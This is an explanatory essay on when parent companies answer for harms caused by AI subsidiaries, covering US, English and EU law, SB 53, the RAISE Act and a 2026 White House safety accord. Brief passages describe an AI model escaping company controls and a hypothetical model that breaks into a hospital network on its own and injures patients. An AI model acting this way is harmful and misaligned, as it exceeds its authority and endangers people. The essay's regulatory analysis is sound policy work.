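AIG had to cover its trading unit's losses because it had guaranteed the unit's debts. Without such a guarantee, a parent company usually doesn't have to pay for harm its subsidiary causes, even if it owns all the shares. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), Justice David Souter called this a general principle of corporate law.

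Limited liability does not protect a company from claims over what its own division does. Google DeepMind is mostly a division of Google, so people harmed by Gemini could claim against everything Google owns, including its search and cloud businesses. Limited liability still protects Alphabet, as Google's parent, but Google earns most of the group's income.

### When a parent has to pay

*U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript* (Cannon and Michaels, 2003) describes two main ways around the general rule. In the first, a court "pierces the corporate veil", which means it treats the parent as responsible for the subsidiary's debts. Courts normally do this only if the parent has misused the subsidiary, for example to commit fraud. In a 1991 study of about 1,600 American veil-piercing cases, the legal scholar Robert Thompson found that courts pierced the veil in 37% of those where the shareholder was another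 company. Few people sue without some evidence of abuse, so the rate for all subsidiaries that cause harm must be far lower.

A parent can also be liable for its own actions, which was the main issue in *Bestfoods*. In 1965 CPC International, which later renamed itself Bestfoods, set up a subsidiary to buy a chemical plant in Michigan. The plant polluted the soil and groundwater for years, and the government wanted CPC to help pay for a clean-up costing tens of millions of dollars. The trial judge held CPC liable, mainly because it owned the subsidiary and had put its own people on the board and in senior jobs.

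The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. It said the judge should have asked whether CPC ran the plant, particularly its waste disposal and environmental compliance, rather than whether CPC ran the subsidiary. A parent may monitor a subsidiary's results, supervise its budget and set general policies without becoming liable. Courts presume that someone who holds posts at both companies is acting for the subsidiary when doing the subsidiary's work.

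CPC's environmental affairs director, G.R.D. Williams, had no post at the subsidiary but still told it how to answer regulators. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether Williams had gone beyond normal oversight. In 2001 that court decided he had not, and CPC won.

*Bestfoods* interpreted a pollution law, so it wouldn't settle a lawsuit over an AI model, but courts have made similar distinctions in accident cases. After two workers died in a 1995 refinery fire, their families claimed that the parent company's budget cuts had made the refinery unsafe. The Illinois Supreme Court decided in 2007 that a tight budget alone doesn't make a parent liable. The families would have to show that the parent had specifically directed how the subsidiary carried out the cuts, disregarding the subsidiary's own judgement, and that injuries were foreseeable.

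If a SpaceX executive with no job at xAI ordered xAI's engineers to remove a safety filter from Grok, the case against SpaceX would be stronger than the one against CPC. If Elon Musk gave the same order while running both companies, a court would start by presuming that he was acting for xAI. The presumption would weaken if the order plainly hurt xAI and helped the rest of SpaceX.

These rules could discourage a parent from getting involved in safety. If it sends its own experts to approve every release, victims can argue that it ran the hazardous activity, whereas a parent that only sets a budget is less likely to be held liable. After *Bestfoods* strengthened limited liability for some parents, their plants released more toxic waste.

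### Group-wide policies in English law

English courts are more willing to consider holding a parent responsible for its safety policies. In 2012 the Court of Appeal held the building materials company Cape liable to David Chandler, who had developed asbestosis from working for its subsidiary. Cape knew more about asbestos than the subsidiary did, and its own medical and scientific staff had dealt with the danger across the group.

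In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), about 1,800 Zambian villagers sued the owner of a copper mine and its London-based parent, Vedanta, alleging that the mine had polluted their water. The UK Supreme Court let the case continue. It said a parent's duty depends on how far it takes over, supervises or advises on the activity that causes harm. Group-wide rules can create a duty if they contain a dangerous mistake, or if the parent trains the subsidiary's staff to follow them and enforces them. A parent may also take on a duty by publicly claiming to supervise its subsidiaries when it doesn't.

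*Okpabi v Shell* (2021) concerned oil spills in Nigeria. The Court of Appeal had thrown out the claim against Shell's parent company, partly because it thought group-wide policies alone couldn't create a duty of care. The Supreme Court disagreed and let the case proceed. It noted that Shell ran its group along business lines that cut across its legal companies, so internal documents might show that the parent was managing the Nigerian operations.

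Many AI groups also have reporting lines that cross company boundaries. An English court might therefore look past the separate legal status of DeepMind's British company and ask who in the group decided how to test a model. But *Vedanta* and *Okpabi* were preliminary rulings on whether the claims could go ahead, and the court did not find the parent liable in either case. Most people harmed by an American company's model would also have to sue under the law of a country other than England.

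### California's SB 53

The new AI laws mostly require developers to publish and report information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to any person or company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The strictest duties apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

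A lab with $20 million in sales would therefore count as large if Amazon owned it, but not if it were independent. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* says affiliates could include major investors, but SB 53's definition seems to cover only investors with control.

The duties fall on the company that trained the model, although the parent's revenue helps determine which rules apply. If xAI trained the model, xAI has to publish a safety framework and follow it, and SpaceX doesn't. If the lab is a division, the whole company has these duties, including the divisions that sell the model.

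A large developer must explain in its framework how it reviews risks before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally", and how it would deal with a model that gets around the company's controls. It sends summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public can't request these summaries.

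Under SB 53, a developer must publish a summary of its risk tests by the time it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. Google's search team isn't a third party to Google DeepMind if both belong to the same company. It is less clear whether Starlink, which SpaceX runs, is a third party to xAI, because SB 53 doesn't define "third party". If it is, xAI would have to publish the summary before Starlink could use a new model; otherwise, the public might learn nothing about the tests until a later release.

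SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks. A risk qualifies if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, and if it involves weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes by an unsupervised model, or a model escaping control. Amazon's 13-hour outage and Grok's sexualised images fall outside this definition. The definition also excludes harm from the federal government's lawful activities, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The law may therefore have little effect on Google's classified work for the Pentagon.

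Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, of up to $1 million per violation. SpaceX's AI segment took in that much about every 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* that SB 53 doesn't impose "downstream liability" on developers, so victims still have to rely on ordinary law.

### Whistleblowers in a group

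SB 53 also protects employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over them, or a colleague with similar duties who can investigate or fix the problem. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their firing, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

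Large developers must also let these employees report dangers anonymously, give them monthly updates, and share the reports with their own officers and directors every quarter. In a group, the parent company's directors may have more power than the developer's. If xAI is the developer, it can meet the requirement by telling its own board, and SpaceX's directors might hear nothing. An employee who writes directly to a SpaceX director may also have to argue about whether that director has authority over xAI's staff.

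The narrow definition of a protected employee leaves out many people in sister businesses. An engineer in a cloud division might be the first to see a model attack a customer's network, but would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A parent could fix both problems by opening the lab's reporting channel to the whole group and sending the reports to the group board.

### New York's RAISE Act

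Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a replacement on 27 March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models*. The replacement is much closer to California's law than the first version was. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report safety incidents. They must report within 72 hours, according to The Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026), while California usually allows 15 days.

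New York will also require large developers to file a statement that identifies their main owners, including the ultimate parent in some cases, and to update it if the ownership changes, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. If the rule had applied in February 2026, SpaceX's purchase of xAI would have required an update. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). A year of fines would total $365,000, which is trivial for a large group, but PolicyRisk says a developer without a current statement also can't develop or run a frontier model in New York.

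The Department of Financial Services will enforce the act and can write detailed rules under it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department already supervises banks and insurers, many of which belong to groups, so it has experience tracing risks between a parent and its subsidiaries. Its rules could clarify when a sister company's use of a model counts as internal.

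### The European Union's AI Act

In the EU, most duties fall on a model's "provider", the company that develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the European market under its own name or trademark. A parent that sells its subsidiary's model under its own brand could therefore be the provider, even though the subsidiary would be the developer under California's law.

Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A company that builds its own model into a product for sale has also put the model on the market. But the duties don't apply to a model used only internally, unless that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. If Google used an unreleased model only to help its engineers write code, it might have no duties for that model yet.

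The EU published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help providers comply. Its safety chapter is unusually specific about who inside a company is responsible for what:

| Task | Who might do it |
|---|---|
| Oversee how the company manages serious risks | A committee of the board |
| Manage the risks from particular models | The heads of research or product |
| Support and monitor that work | A chief risk officer who doesn't also run research or product development |
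| Check that the system works | Internal audit or outside assessors |

This is close to the three lines model, with the board above it. A company that signs the chapter must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A safety team that can't get chips could cite that promise, though "enough" is very open to dispute. The code is less helpful if the provider is a subsidiary, because the subsidiary could assign all four tasks to its own people while the parent still controlled its budget.

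By August 2025, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had signed the whole code, as had OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. None of the large Chinese groups had signed. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the AI Act, but they must show in some other way that they comply.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine can depend on whether the Commission counts the lab's revenue or the group's. For SpaceX in 2025, 3% of the AI segment's revenue would be $96 million, and 3% of the group's would be about $560 million. EU competition law usually counts the whole group, but no court has yet decided whether the same approach applies to AI developers.

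SpaceX expects these laws to affect its shareholders whichever company they bind. Its prospectus listed the EU, California and New York laws among the regulatory risks facing xAI, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026).

### One accident, three companies

Suppose a parent owns three separate companies, Lab, Cloud and App. Lab trains a model and licenses it to App under Lab's name. Cloud runs the model on its servers, and App offers it to customers in California, New York and Europe. Without any human instruction, the model breaks into a hospital's network and shuts down the hospital's equipment. Sixty patients are seriously injured.

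| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Lab, which trained the model | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Lab | New York State | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, if the provider has signed the code | Lab, which put the model on the market | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 15 days for serious injuries alone |

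If patients are still in immediate danger, California's law also requires Lab to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. If the parent had sold the model under its own name, it would have to report in Europe, while Lab would still have to report in California and New York.

Neither Cloud nor App has to report under these rules, although customers might complain to App first. Suppose App learns of the accident on 1 March but doesn't tell Lab until 20 March. Lab's 15 days in California would then run until 4 April, more than a month after App learned of the accident. If all three were divisions of one company, that company would probably have discovered the accident on 1 March and have to report by 16 March. A parent can prevent this delay by requiring every subsidiary to tell the lab about incidents immediately.

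### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The first four are diversified groups. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

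The companies promised four layers of checks, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026). They agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team make sure the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to assess it independently, and make an independent board committee responsible for overseeing all this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

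In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. They have no deadline for finishing the audits, as Stan notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

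It is unclear whether the auditors will examine only the lab or the whole group. The promise covers each company's models "during training and deployment", which suggests that auditors should also examine the products that use those models. But a company could read it as covering only the lab's own tests and release decisions. An auditor who examined only xAI's lab might never see the instructions that X gave Grok before it praised Hitler. One who examined only Google DeepMind might not learn how the Pentagon uses Gemini, or what access Google's engineers give to agents.

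It is uncertain whether one signatory is xAI or SpaceX. Duball lists xAI, but the White House named SpaceX in December. If xAI made the promise, a committee of its own board might satisfy it, and SpaceX could replace that board. If SpaceX made the promise, the committee would belong to the group board and could send an auditor to X or Starlink. The same problem arises at Google, because the directors from outside the group's management sit on Alphabet's board.

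In practice, whether the division or the group is held responsible will probably depend on who hires the auditor. The head of a lab can give the auditor access to the lab's records but not to those of a sister division. A committee of the group board can order every division to cooperate, and it has less reason to keep a problem inside the lab. But the group still pays the auditor, and an auditor who wants to be rehired may agree to a narrower audit than the risks require.

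### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Kim's lawsuit against xAI and SpaceX shows how a safety complaint can come to involve a parent company that had nothing to do with the original dispute. Kim, who joined xAI in 2024 and soon held a senior job, says Musk expected proper safety testing, but Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored this and rejected the safeguards Kim wanted. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim alleges that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to xAI's leaders.

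Kim sued in a California state court, seeking damages and a declaration that both companies broke California's labour laws (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*). These are allegations, and the court has not decided the case.

SpaceX bought xAI about five months after the firing, so under the general rule it wouldn't be liable merely because it now owns xAI. Kim would need another reason to hold SpaceX liable, for instance that it took over xAI's legal obligations in the merger. If he can win only against xAI, SpaceX's shareholders would still bear the cost, because a payout would lower xAI's value.

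SB 53's whistleblower rules took effect in January 2026, too late to cover Kim. They might not have covered him anyway, because he worked on improving the model after its initial training and would have had to show that he was responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. If they had applied, he could have reported Ba anonymously, and xAI would have had to pass the report to its other officers and directors within about three months. As it was, if Kim's account is true, Ba could end his job before he spoke to anyone more senior.
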